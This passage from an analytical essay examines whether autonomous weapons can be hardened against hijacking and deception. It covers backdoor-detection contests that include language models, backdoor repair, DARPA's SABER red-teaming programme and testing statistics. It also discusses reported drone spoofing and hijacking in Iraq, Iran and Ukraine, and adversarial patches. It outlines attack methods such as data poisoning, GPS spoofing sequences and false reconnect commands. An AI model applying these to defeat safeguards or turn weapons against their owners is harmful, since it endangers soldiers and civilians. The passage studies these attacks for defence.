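1. Choose a label that an attacker might want, such as "civilian".
2. Search for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to many ordinary images.
3. If such a pattern exists and works reliably, treat it as a possible trigger.

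The main measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with a backdoor than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. These are the best results from trigger inversion in some of the contests:

| Type of model | Date of contest | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
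| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.96 could catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones, because AUC does not measure the detection rate. If half the models have backdoors, as in one of the contest's training sets, nine out of ten alarms are correct. But if an army checks 1,000 models and only ten have backdoors, the detector catches nine of the ten and also flags 99 clean models, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. The army would have to investigate 108 models and would still put one backdoored model into service.

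Even the perfect score for language models offers limited reassurance, because the organisers had admitted only models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later tried the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models that included some with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing, though 12 models is a small sample. In an earlier contest with question-answering models, less reliable backdoors had made little difference. An attacker might choose an unreliable backdoor on purpose if the weapon will encounter the trigger many times.

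False alarms are partly a matter of definition. Clean models can learn bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an enemy can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans. An army might want to find them, even though the contest counted flagging them as a mistake.

The detectors also tended to be specific to the contest. NIST, the American standards institute that ran the tests, warned that its leaderboard scores show only how well a detector did on the data used. Many of the planted backdoors were simple, and the largest language models tested had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. There is also a theorem that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, so no contest could produce a detector that finds them all.

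### Removing a backdoor

Towards the end, the teams tried to repair corrupted models instead of just finding them. The organisers scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair lowers an attack's success rate from 90% to 9% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 72%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For clean models, fidelity is only the second factor, the share of accuracy the model keeps.

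On image classifiers, one method corrected the model's internal signals by comparing them with those from 300 reference images. The final report gives its fidelity as 0.94 in one passage and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for simply deleting suspicious weights. Repairing language models was much harder. In a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and attacks still succeeded 66% of the time after the repair. Another team reduced the attack success rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-choice general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

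Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where a model came from and a dedicated red team. An army that doubts the model in a weapon would do better to train a new one than to repair it, if it has the means.

### SABER takes the red team outdoors

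Researchers disagree about how dangerous some of these attacks are outside the laboratory. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found that digital patches were very hard to get working in real overhead images, where vehicle size, camera angle and light vary, and concluded that they were not yet a serious threat. Four years later, the printed patch made by Wang and colleagues fooled an unprotected detector, though only on a single street with a fixed camera. An army could not predict from either result how such an attack would affect its own drone in battle.

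DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in March 2025 to investigate the security risks of battlefield AI in operation, which DARPA's *SABER* describes as "largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told bidders in a presentation that red-teaming of AI under operational conditions did not exist, and that the Pentagon had neither a testing ground for it nor guidelines for certifying red teams (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*).

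SABER has two main exercises. In the first, a driverless ground vehicle crosses rough terrain while the red team tries to slow it down by interfering with what it perceives. In the second, a rotor drone flies reconnaissance and strike missions without direct human control while the red team tries to make the missions fail. The vehicle may carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, laser scanners and radar, while the drone relies mainly on its cameras.

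The red team can combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. For example, it might jam a drone's radio link to make it rely on its own software, and then deceive its camera. The team can also poison training data, tamper with the model or corrupt sensor data in transit. Most laboratory studies try one attack at a time on the model alone. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that research had focused too much on the model and neglected the rest of the system.

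According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with different levels of knowledge, from full access to almost none. This should show how well secrecy protects the AI. DARPA excluded language models and told bidders to assume that the machines would not operate in swarms.

The official measure of success concerns the red team, not the weapon:

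R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 km/h to 8 km/h, P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is about 2.14. DARPA wants R to rise by 20% within six months of the start of each exercise. The team could achieve that by cutting its time and cost by 23%, without slowing the vehicle further. A rise in R may therefore mean only that somebody can disrupt the weapon more efficiently, not that the weapon has become easier to disrupt.

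The programme does not cover making the systems more robust, although the red team will tell their developers what it finds. DARPA planned to start in November 2025, spend about four months preparing and then give each exercise nine months. On that schedule, the ground exercise would finish around December 2026 and the drone exercise around September 2027. Participants in the exercises need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication, so the most useful results may stay secret.

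### What a clean test record proves

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask its operator for further instructions. Designers must include safeguards in proportion to the harm an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so officials have to decide how much testing is enough.

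Suppose that they want fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000. If each trial goes wrong with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a weapon's true failure rate were one in 1,000, its chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure would be 0.999^2,995, or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. After about 3,000 clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The number of clean trials they need for this confidence is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate they want to rule out. If the weapon fails once during testing, they need about 4,740 trials in total.

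Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attacks takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. DARPA plans for each SABER experiment to last at least seven days, and 3,000 trials in a week would mean almost 430 a day. Fifty flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Simulation is much cheaper, but it tests the weapon against a programmer's model of the world. Even if a weapon passed all 3,000 trials, a fleet with a failure rate just under one in 1,000 could still hit nearly ten wrong targets in 10,000 attacks.

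The trials must also be independent. A hundred flights over the same village at noon, with the same three trucks, provide much less information than a hundred flights in different places. Strictly speaking, testers must restart the count after updating the detector, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

All of this assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. Careful testers can get reasonably close to that when there is no attacker, but an enemy can deliberately change the mix. Suppose a backdoor makes a detector fail 95% of the time when a certain symbol is on a vehicle's roof, and the symbol turns up by chance in one test scene in a million. The probability of seeing it even once in 3,000 trials is 0.3%, so the weapon will almost certainly pass. The bound is correct for the kind of scenes the testers sampled, but if the enemy then paints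 the symbol on every vehicle, the failure rate rises from below one in 1,000 to 95%.

Including attacks in the trials helps only against similar attacks. If a system completed 3,000 trials against one red team's patches without a failure, testers could put a bound on its failure rate against those patches, but the enemy will look for a different patch. New opponents beat the hardened Go program by finding different attacks.

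Red-teaming is still worth doing, because each successful attack reveals a weakness that somebody can try to fix. When attacks fail, reporting how much effort they took is more useful than calculating a failure rate. The HACMS helicopter withstood six weeks of attack by professionals who had its source code, and the proofs about its kernel also covered attacks that nobody had tried. A learned detector that survived the same six weeks would have no such proof, and an enemy might spend years looking for a way to fool it.

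## What the record of war and captured drones shows

Armies and militias have been interfering with enemy drones for well over a decade. In most publicly known cases, they used radio to watch a drone's video, imitate its operator or give it a false position. Hardly any of these drones chose their own targets, so the cases are better evidence about radio links and navigation than about learned detectors.

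### Attacks on the radio link

The best-documented case exposed only drone video. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reported that militants in Iraq had captured live, unencrypted video from American Predator drones with a $26 program normally used to download films and football matches from satellite broadcasts. AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reported no evidence that the militants could control the drones or disturb their flight.

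American officials had known about the open link since the Bosnian war in the 1990s but assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to exploit it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*. Adding encryption also meant upgrading several parts of an ageing system. Officials left the weakness open for more than ten years, although the remedy was ordinary encryption. This counts against the idea that armies will harden their weapons simply because it is in their interest.

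Some reported takeovers may also have been interceptions. News.ru published *Российский оператор взломал украинский дрон* ("Russian operator hacked a Ukrainian drone"), but the Russian war correspondent it quotes describes only a soldier who could see through the drone's camera, as the militants in Iraq could.

A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" gives a more convincing account of real takeovers in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026). The officer says the unit poses as the operator of Russian drones and sends them false commands. For a time it used a command that told a drone to reconnect. The drone dropped its real controller, failed to find another and fell to the ground. This is one officer's word, but it describes a specific flaw, and the words "for a time" suggest that the trick stopped working. A drone that checked the origin of each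 command, as the rebuilt HACMS quadcopter did, should have ignored the false one.

The same unit exploits drones that turn back when they lose their signal. It jams a drone until the drone retreats, stops jamming until it advances again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. Encryption wouldn't help, because the drone is responding to the lost signal as programmed.

### The American drone that landed in Iran

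In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone. Nobody disputes that Iran had the aircraft. An unnamed Iranian engineer explained the capture in Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*:

1. Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot.
2. They sent false satellite signals, so that its navigation system computed a position over its home base in Afghanistan.
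3. The drone landed by itself at a site in Iran. The site's altitude differed from that of the base by a few metres, which damaged the underside.

On this account, the Iranians cut the control link and then fed false data to the system that took over, so they never had to break the codes that protected the link.

American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Outside experts raised more specific doubts in the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*. Iran would first have had to find a stealth aircraft, which they thought its radars could not do. It would then have had to jam an encrypted military signal at high altitude and replace it with a false one the drone would accept. The RQ-170 also reportedly steers mainly by an inertial system, which measures the aircraft's own movements and uses no outside signal.

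These objections are strong but not conclusive. One expert thought Iran might have managed it with Russian or Chinese help, and a leaked Air Force report from that year described ways to spoof encrypted military receivers. The physical evidence is also inconclusive. Iran argued that an uncontrolled landing would have done more damage, but when it showed the drone on television it covered the landing gear, where a rough landing would cause damage. Most of the experts considered a mechanical or other failure more likely. They are probably right, because the only detailed account of a hijacking comes from one anonymous engineer working for Iran, which benefits from the story.

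### Drones sent off course

The war between Russia and Ukraine provides much better evidence of spoofing. In a common method, according to Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, a strong burst of noise first makes the drone's receiver lose the real satellites. The receiver then searches for a signal and locks onto a false one that is stronger than any other.

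The autopilot flies until the position it reads matches the target's, so a false signal makes the drone miss by the size of the error, in the opposite direction. If the signal shifts the drone's apparent position 50 kilometres east, the drone comes down 50 kilometres west of its target.

Several Ukrainian drones have come down in the wrong country. In March 2026, while Ukraine was attacking Russian ports on the Baltic, drones entered Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. One carrying explosives hit the chimney of an Estonian power station less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). On 7 May two drones hit a Latvian fuel depot and damaged four empty tanks. Nobody was hurt, but the defence minister resigned (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026),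 and the prime minister resigned soon after. A NATO jet shot down another drone over Estonia on 19 May. At least four more strayed into the Baltic states one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

Ukraine has admitted that the drones in Latvia were its own. Russian interference probably played a part. Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia* says the Estonian military reported heavy spoofing and jamming during the May incident, and a navigation expert cited by Mediafax also saw spoofing in live data from the Estonian border. Whether Russia meant to send the drones into NATO countries is less clear. Ukraine's foreign minister said that it did, but Ukraine had just hit an ally's fuel depot and had good reason to blame someone else. Russia could have caused the same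 crashes while only trying to protect its ports. Some of the drones were also flying up to 1,000 kilometres, far enough for small navigational errors to grow large.

Whatever Russia intended, weapons damaged civilian property in countries that weren't at war. Better navigation would have helped both Ukraine, which wanted to hit Russian ports, and the people living near the depot. The case for hardening relies on this overlap of interests.

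Ukraine spoofs Russian weapons as well. Its Lima system makes satellite receivers around Kyiv, including residents' phones, show their location as Lima, Peru. The manufacturer says the system diverted more than 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026, but the New York Times could not confirm this, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru*. Russia launched about 36,400 long-range drones in the first half of the year, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, an average of 18,200 per quarter. At that rate, the manufacturer's figure would be more than half of all the drones launched at the country.

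Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, gave a lower figure. He said about 40% of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn were diverted, according to Dima (2026), in *Ucraina și Rusia, cursă tehnologică în războiul electronic*. Kyiv is probably the best-protected city in Ukraine, so a national share above 50% looks too high. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side.

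Better receivers can recover some of the lost accuracy. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the improvement to modernised satellite navigation. Some antennas can also filter out false signals, though they are still expensive. An army can therefore harden a weapon's navigation without letting it choose what to attack.

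### How jamming led to machine vision

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves small drones that pilots steer by live video. If the enemy jams the radio link, the pilot sees nothing and the drone usually misses. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Jamming was a major cause, but the estimate covers losses of every kind.

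One remedy is to replace the radio with a thin optical cable that unwinds behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Insurgents in Iraq had likewise replaced the radio detonators on their roadside bombs with buried wires after American troops began jamming the signals. The drawback is that cable drones can only reach targets up to about 20 kilometres away.

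Machine vision avoids that limit by letting the drone finish an attack alone. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. A tracker like those in consumer drones then steers the drone into the target, even if the link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, reports that the range of target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

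A drone of this kind is only semi-autonomous, and CSIS found that people in Ukraine still made the decisions to attack. But a drone that can recognise vehicles and fly into them without a link already has most of what an autonomous weapon needs. The remaining step, letting the software choose the vehicle, could require only a change to the program. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two weapons with AI capabilities as already deployed, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout, and say that the Lancet reportedly finds and attacks targets by itself.

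The British government is also looking for drones that can operate without a communications link. In *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, the UK Ministry of Defence invites companies to build models that could keep swarms working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. The ministry promises "appropriate human involvement", which might mean that a person approves each attack or only sets the mission.

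Jamming has also made Russia's long-range drones more autonomous, in a cruder way. HotNews' *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima* describes this happening over Kyiv in the autumn of 2026. Ukrainian spoofing was diverting many of the Shahed drones that navigated by satellite, so Russia gave operators radio control of them, and in October the drones struck bridges and depots more successfully. Ukraine then jammed the radio. The drones stayed in the air and wandered over the city searching for a signal, which gave air defences more time to shoot them down. Russia then had the drones use their own sensors to fly on from their last satellite position, for example towards a point in the city centre.

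Beskrestnov described the result as Kyiv being shelled practically "at random", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The drone attack of 2 December killed at least nine people in and around the capital and injured 49. No one can say how many of them would have escaped if the drones had kept their satellite or radio guidance, since Russia might have aimed at the city centre anyway. Still, Russia had made its drones harder to stop by jamming but no better at finding military targets.

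These drones may not strictly be autonomous weapons, since flying to a point in a city doesn't require selecting a target. But both these drones and the small ones with trackers became more autonomous because people protected them against interference. Hardening a weapon against jamming can therefore remove a person's chance to call off the attack.

### Hit rates and numbers

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone succeeds independently with probability p, an army needs an average of 1/p drones for each success. That is about 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%, which roughly matches CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now achieve what previously took eight or nine.

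The improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. CSIS also describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 15% to 75% would be fivefold. Those interviewed included manufacturers, who have an interest in high figures. A strike can also count as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, even if it doesn't hit a particular point on it.

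A Ukrainian trial in 2026 gives some independent support. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed. A module that hits with probability p passes such a test with probability

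3p² − 2p³

A module that hits 70% of the time would pass a test about 78% of the time, so six passes out of seven are what one would expect from modules as good as CSIS describes. But a module that hit only half the time would still pass half its tests. The trial also set out to test guidance against moving vehicles, not against vehicles an enemy had disguised.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the drones that guide themselves. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* (Defense Daily) reports a tenfold rise in 2026 but gives no starting number. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) shows that recorded drone hits of all kinds rose over roughly the same period, from about 105,800 in January to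 257,264 in October. If the two counts are comparable, the AI-guided share of hits grew about fourfold, but without a starting number that could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 10% to 40%.

### Tyres on bombers

There are few public cases of anyone trying to deceive a weapon's image recognition. In the best-known case, satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. A NATO official told CNN at the time that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft against drones, but that it was unclear whether they would have any effect.

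A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example of how to confuse image recognition. Moore said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Some missiles compare their camera image with a stored picture of the target, and the tyres could prevent a match by breaking up the aircraft's outline.

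This explanation is plausible, since much smaller changes fool detectors in the laboratory. But Moore was describing a general weakness of models, not an actual case of a missile missing a bomber. The tyres might also have been meant to absorb fragments or the blast of a small warhead. They may also be just improvised camouflage, unlike an adversarial patch.

Camouflage and decoys are common in Ukraine, and CSIS writes that AI software can identify some that fool people. It adds that the models need a constant supply of new battlefield images because the enemy keeps improving its disguises. A detector might therefore work well one month and badly the next, even if nobody had attacked it with an adversarial patch.

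### Patriots and friendly aircraft

Some of the most serious errors by automated weapons were not caused by an attacker. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that countries have had air defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles can leave people too little time to react. Armies have seldom used these modes in war, but Scharre pointed to accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot system hit friendly aircraft.

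During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile.

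The Patriot sorted targets by fixed rules about speed, height and direction, not by a learned model, so adversarial training would have been irrelevant. A working identification signal and a link to other radars would have helped more. Hardening includes securing such signals, because an enemy who could copy them might pass as a friend, but the problem in 2003 was that the signal was missing.

The case also weakens the argument of Amoroso and colleagues that a human is a dependable safeguard. The Patriot batteries had human operators, but they had little time and no independent view of the aircraft. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. A soldier asked to approve a drone's target from a single label and score would be in much the same position.

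### What stays out of the record

An army that finds a way to hijack enemy drones has good reason to keep quiet, since the enemy will fix the flaw once it knows. Harry Raduege, a retired American general, disputed Iran's claim to have hijacked the RQ-170 by arguing that nobody with such a capability would want to reveal it. If he is right, the public record leaves out some of the most successful attacks and includes boasts about attacks that never happened.

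The owner of a lost weapon also has reasons to distort the truth. American officials preferred to attribute their loss to a malfunction rather than an Iranian success. Ukraine preferred to blame Russian interference rather than its own navigational error, because its drones had landed in allied countries. Both explanations may be true, but each was the less embarrassing one for the government that gave it.

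Ukraine's hit counts are better documented than most wartime figures because specialists check the video of each strike, but they are still a poor guide to how reliable the drones are. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) explains that units earn points for confirmed hits and can spend them on equipment. Soldiers therefore have a strong reason to document hits but no such reason to document misses. The ministry recorded 819,737 hits in 2025, but calculating a hit rate also requires the number of launches. Video may also miss many of the attacks that matter most here, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't send back its last seconds of footage. Unless a second drone is watching, nobody will know whether it hit a military target, civilians or nothing at all.

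For the same reasons, the lack of public cases of adversarial patches working in combat is only weak evidence that they never have. A drone that misses because of a patch usually destroys itself, and its owner sees only another miss. Suppose patches had worked 100 times and each success had an independent 1% chance of becoming public. The probability that the public would have heard of none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone who first thought it equally likely that patches had worked 100 times or never would, after hearing of no cases, still see a 27% chance that they had worked 100 times. The 1% is a guess, but the true figure could easily be lower.

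Armies may also have had little use for patches so far. Few drones relied on machine vision until recently, and jamming was a cheaper way to stop the others. As more weapons keep attacking after their link fails, the enemy will have more reason to deceive their cameras. Ukraine may be the first to find out how well that works, since its forces already collect vast amounts of video from their drones. Analysts could search it for cases where the tracker drifted off a vehicle shortly before impact, though Ukraine would have good military reasons not to publish the results.

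## Whether hardening lowers the total risk

Hardening can make each autonomous weapon safer without lowering the total risk. An army that trusts its drones more may buy more of them, supervise them less or send them on more dangerous missions. These weapons also do some harm that has nothing to do with hijacking, which even a perfect defence would not prevent.

### Which of the six risks it reaches

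Hardening is most effective against takeover by an enemy. The HACMS helicopter withstood attacks by hackers who had its source code, and the same methods could protect the flight computer and radio link of an autonomous weapon. The main gap is that an enemy could still take control by stealing an authorised user's identity.

Hardening is less dependable against deception. Better antennas and receivers help against spoofing, but hardened detectors still fail against many attacks designed to fool them. Most of the research is on patches that hide a vehicle, and very little is on patches that make a bus look like a tank.

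Hardening could make errors rarer or more common when there is no attacker. The hardened car detector that Wang and colleagues tested was less confident about moving cars even without a patch, so an army could gain protection against patches but lose some reliability in ordinary use.

Hardening blocks one cause of unwanted escalation, a third party who sets it off on purpose. It does not address escalation that begins without interference, and it does not prevent the owner from deliberately using the weapons unlawfully.

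Hardening has little effect on the spread of autonomous weapons. Encryption may stop a militia from reusing a drone it has captured, but the militia can buy or build another. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) consider worldwide availability inevitable and call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile. Published defences are as easy to copy as any other software, so militias can harden their drones too.

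### Whether anyone can secure these weapons

In *Subverting Skynet* (2022), a paper for a conference on cyber conflict, Maschmeyer doubts that hardening can achieve even this much. Autonomous weapons follow logical rules and routines, which Maschmeyer argues inevitably contain flaws. An adversary who finds a flaw can disable the weapon or turn it against its owner. Maschmeyer calls this subversion and describes three ways to do it: manipulating the algorithm during design, poisoning the training data, and altering the physical objects the weapon responds to. Maschmeyer concludes that no technical fixes are currently available.

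Maschmeyer proposes two strategic remedies. An army can use counterintelligence to find and stop saboteurs, and it can keep enough human forces to defeat its own autonomous weapons if they go rogue. Both remedies reduce the value of the weapons. An army that needs 1,000 crewed vehicles to guard against 1,000 robotic ones has saved neither money nor soldiers. Maschmeyer therefore thinks that, for now, the challenges of deploying autonomous weapons outweigh the opportunities.

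Maschmeyer's claim that flaws are inevitable is too strong for ordinary software, as the proofs about the HACMS helicopter's kernel show. It is more convincing for learned models, because some backdoors are provably undetectable and adaptive attacks have broken most defences that lack a proof. No technical fix cures the problem completely, but hardening is worthwhile if it usefully reduces the problem, and several defences have done so in tests.

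An army that keeps crewed forces in reserve because it fears subversion can automate only part of its forces. Successful hardening would reduce that fear, so the army could automate more.

Eckersley recommended in 2018 that, until someone solves the problem, armies should not use machine learning where an enemy can shape its input, either directly or by an indirect route that planners could foresee. They could instead use it for logistics, for diagnosing and repairing equipment, and for defending computer networks. Network defence is an odd inclusion, because software that looks for intruders has to read what they send. But a mistake there is usually easier to undo than a missile strike.

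The detector in an autonomous weapon can't meet Eckersley's condition, because it has to examine the enemy. Armies use such detectors anyway, and drones in Ukraine now recognise vehicles and fly into them. Attackers can still fool the best models, so this use doesn't show that Eckersley's advice was wrong. The advice was also conditional. If hardening succeeded, one of Eckersley's main objections to machine learning in targeting would disappear, but Eckersley considers accidental conflict between automated forces an even greater danger.

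### Whether armies need outside help

Even if useful hardening is possible, it may not be a good use of time or money for people outside the armed forces. An army whose drones attack its own troops loses soldiers, equipment and perhaps a battle, so it already has good reason to prevent hijacking. On this view, hijacking is not an externality (a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it), and a charity that funded the research would be paying for something the army would have bought anyway.

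A version of this argument also applies to civilians. No army will adopt software that can't tell its own soldiers' uniforms from the enemy's, and software that can do that should also be able to tell an enemy uniform from civilian clothes.

Armies do have this incentive, but it is not always strong enough. The Pentagon left the Predator's video link unencrypted for more than ten years after officials learned of the weakness. In wartime, delay can also kill soldiers. If a new drone would save 20 soldiers a month and hardening it takes six months, 120 more soldiers die during the wait. A commander may reasonably decide to use the drone unprotected, which exposes civilians near the front to a weapon that the enemy can deceive.

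Secrecy is another obstacle. Eckersley expects governments to be tempted to classify research on robustness and to race one another for it, and argues that they should publish it. The United States and Russia would each be worse off if the other deployed weapons that reacted unpredictably to situations missing from their training data. Secrecy can also leave a country's own weapons exposed, because armies borrow models and tools from civilian research. If an intelligence agency finds a flaw in widely used software and keeps it secret for use in attacks, the same flaw may be present in its own country's drones. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report such flaws or keep them, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and Eckersley wants it to give more weight to defence.

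An army has the least incentive to harden its weapons when the harm from hijacking falls on civilians. Suppose a defence costs $10 million, would save the army $6 million in lost drones and failed missions, and would spare civilians $20 million worth of harm. The total benefit is 2.6 times the cost, but an army that counts only its own losses won't buy the defence. Most armies give civilian deaths some weight, for legal, political and moral reasons, but perhaps not full weight when the civilians live in an enemy country. The comparison with uniforms doesn't settle this, because an army can protect its own troops with radio beacons that civilians don't carry.

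Armies and civilians also have different priorities. A patch that hides a tank lets a dangerous enemy escape, while one that makes a bus look like a tank wastes one of the army's drones and gets the passengers killed. An army would probably fund defenses against the first kind before the second, and published research also concentrates on the first. Outside researchers could therefore contribute most by working on defenses against false targets.

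A team that develops a defence should count only the difference it makes. Suppose a defence would prevent 50 wrongful deaths a year and the army would have developed it in five years. A team that delivers it in three years prevents 100 deaths, because the army's own version would have prevented the later ones.

Armies already depend on outsiders for general hardening methods. University researchers developed much of adversarial training and randomized smoothing, and Eckersley noted that companies, universities and non-profit laboratories appeared to have most of the funding for AI research. Most of these researchers would have done the same work even if autonomous weapons didn't exist. One more team would make little difference to such a large field, but it might help considerably with a neglected problem such as false targets seen from above.

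A donor might do better to fund something other than hardening. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropists, recommends research on strategic risks and on confidence-building measures, which are arrangements, such as regular dialogue, that make accidental war less likely. The risks it lists include faster decisions, accidents in complex systems, and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily). Hardening does little to reduce any of these. They are also problems between countries, so no army can remove them by securing its own weapons.

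### Software that can only stop an attack

Some software would be worth hardening because it protects civilians directly. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a simple system that can only abort strikes on targets that people have selected through the normal military process. As the weapon approaches, the system looks for signs of people or places that the laws of war protect, such as a red cross, a signal of surrender or the programmed location of a hospital. If it finds one that the planners didn't expect, it calls off the attack and records what happened. An army could put this software in an ordinary guided missile as well as in an autonomous weapon.

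Galliott and Scholz contrast this with the "ethical governor", a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. The governor is meant to determine everything that the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit, including whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. That takes far more interpretation, and they think it leaves more room for fatal errors.

An important advantage of the simpler system is that deceiving it can waste the weapon but can't add a civilian target, as long as the planners don't become careless because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. If an attacker hides a red cross from the system, the weapon carries out a strike it would have carried out anyway, and if an attacker makes the system detect a red cross that isn't there, the weapon spares the target.

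An enemy could paint a red cross on an armoured vehicle. Galliott and Scholz reply that the laws of war forbid this and that an army could check suspicious markings with the Red Cross. The weapon also reacts only to markings that the planners didn't expect, so they can allow for false markings they know about. This works better for buildings than for vehicles, since a crew can paint a vehicle after the planners last saw it.

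Galliott and Scholz's answer on adversarial inputs is out of date. They cited a 2017 experiment in which altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier did not fool detectors, but researchers have since fooled detectors with printed patches. They also called for more research and wanted to publish the code and test images so that others could attack and improve the system. An enemy could use the same code to practise making weapons abort, which would harm the army but not civilians.

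The proposal would protect only some of the people at risk. Most civilians carry no protected symbol, so the passengers on a bus would be safe only if the system recognised buses too. A government that intends to attack civilians can leave the software out.

Another argument for hardening is that defenders may need secure autonomous weapons to stop those of attackers. If militias and aggressive governments are going to build autonomous weapons anyway, their victims will need defences that react as quickly, and a defence that the attacker can hijack might be worse than none. The argument is plausible for weapons that shoot down drones. An interceptor above a military base can follow a rule to attack only small flying objects, so it is much less likely to kill civilians than a drone hunting for vehicles. But the argument doesn't show that anyone needs autonomous weapons that attack people or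 vehicles on the ground.

### Trust and use

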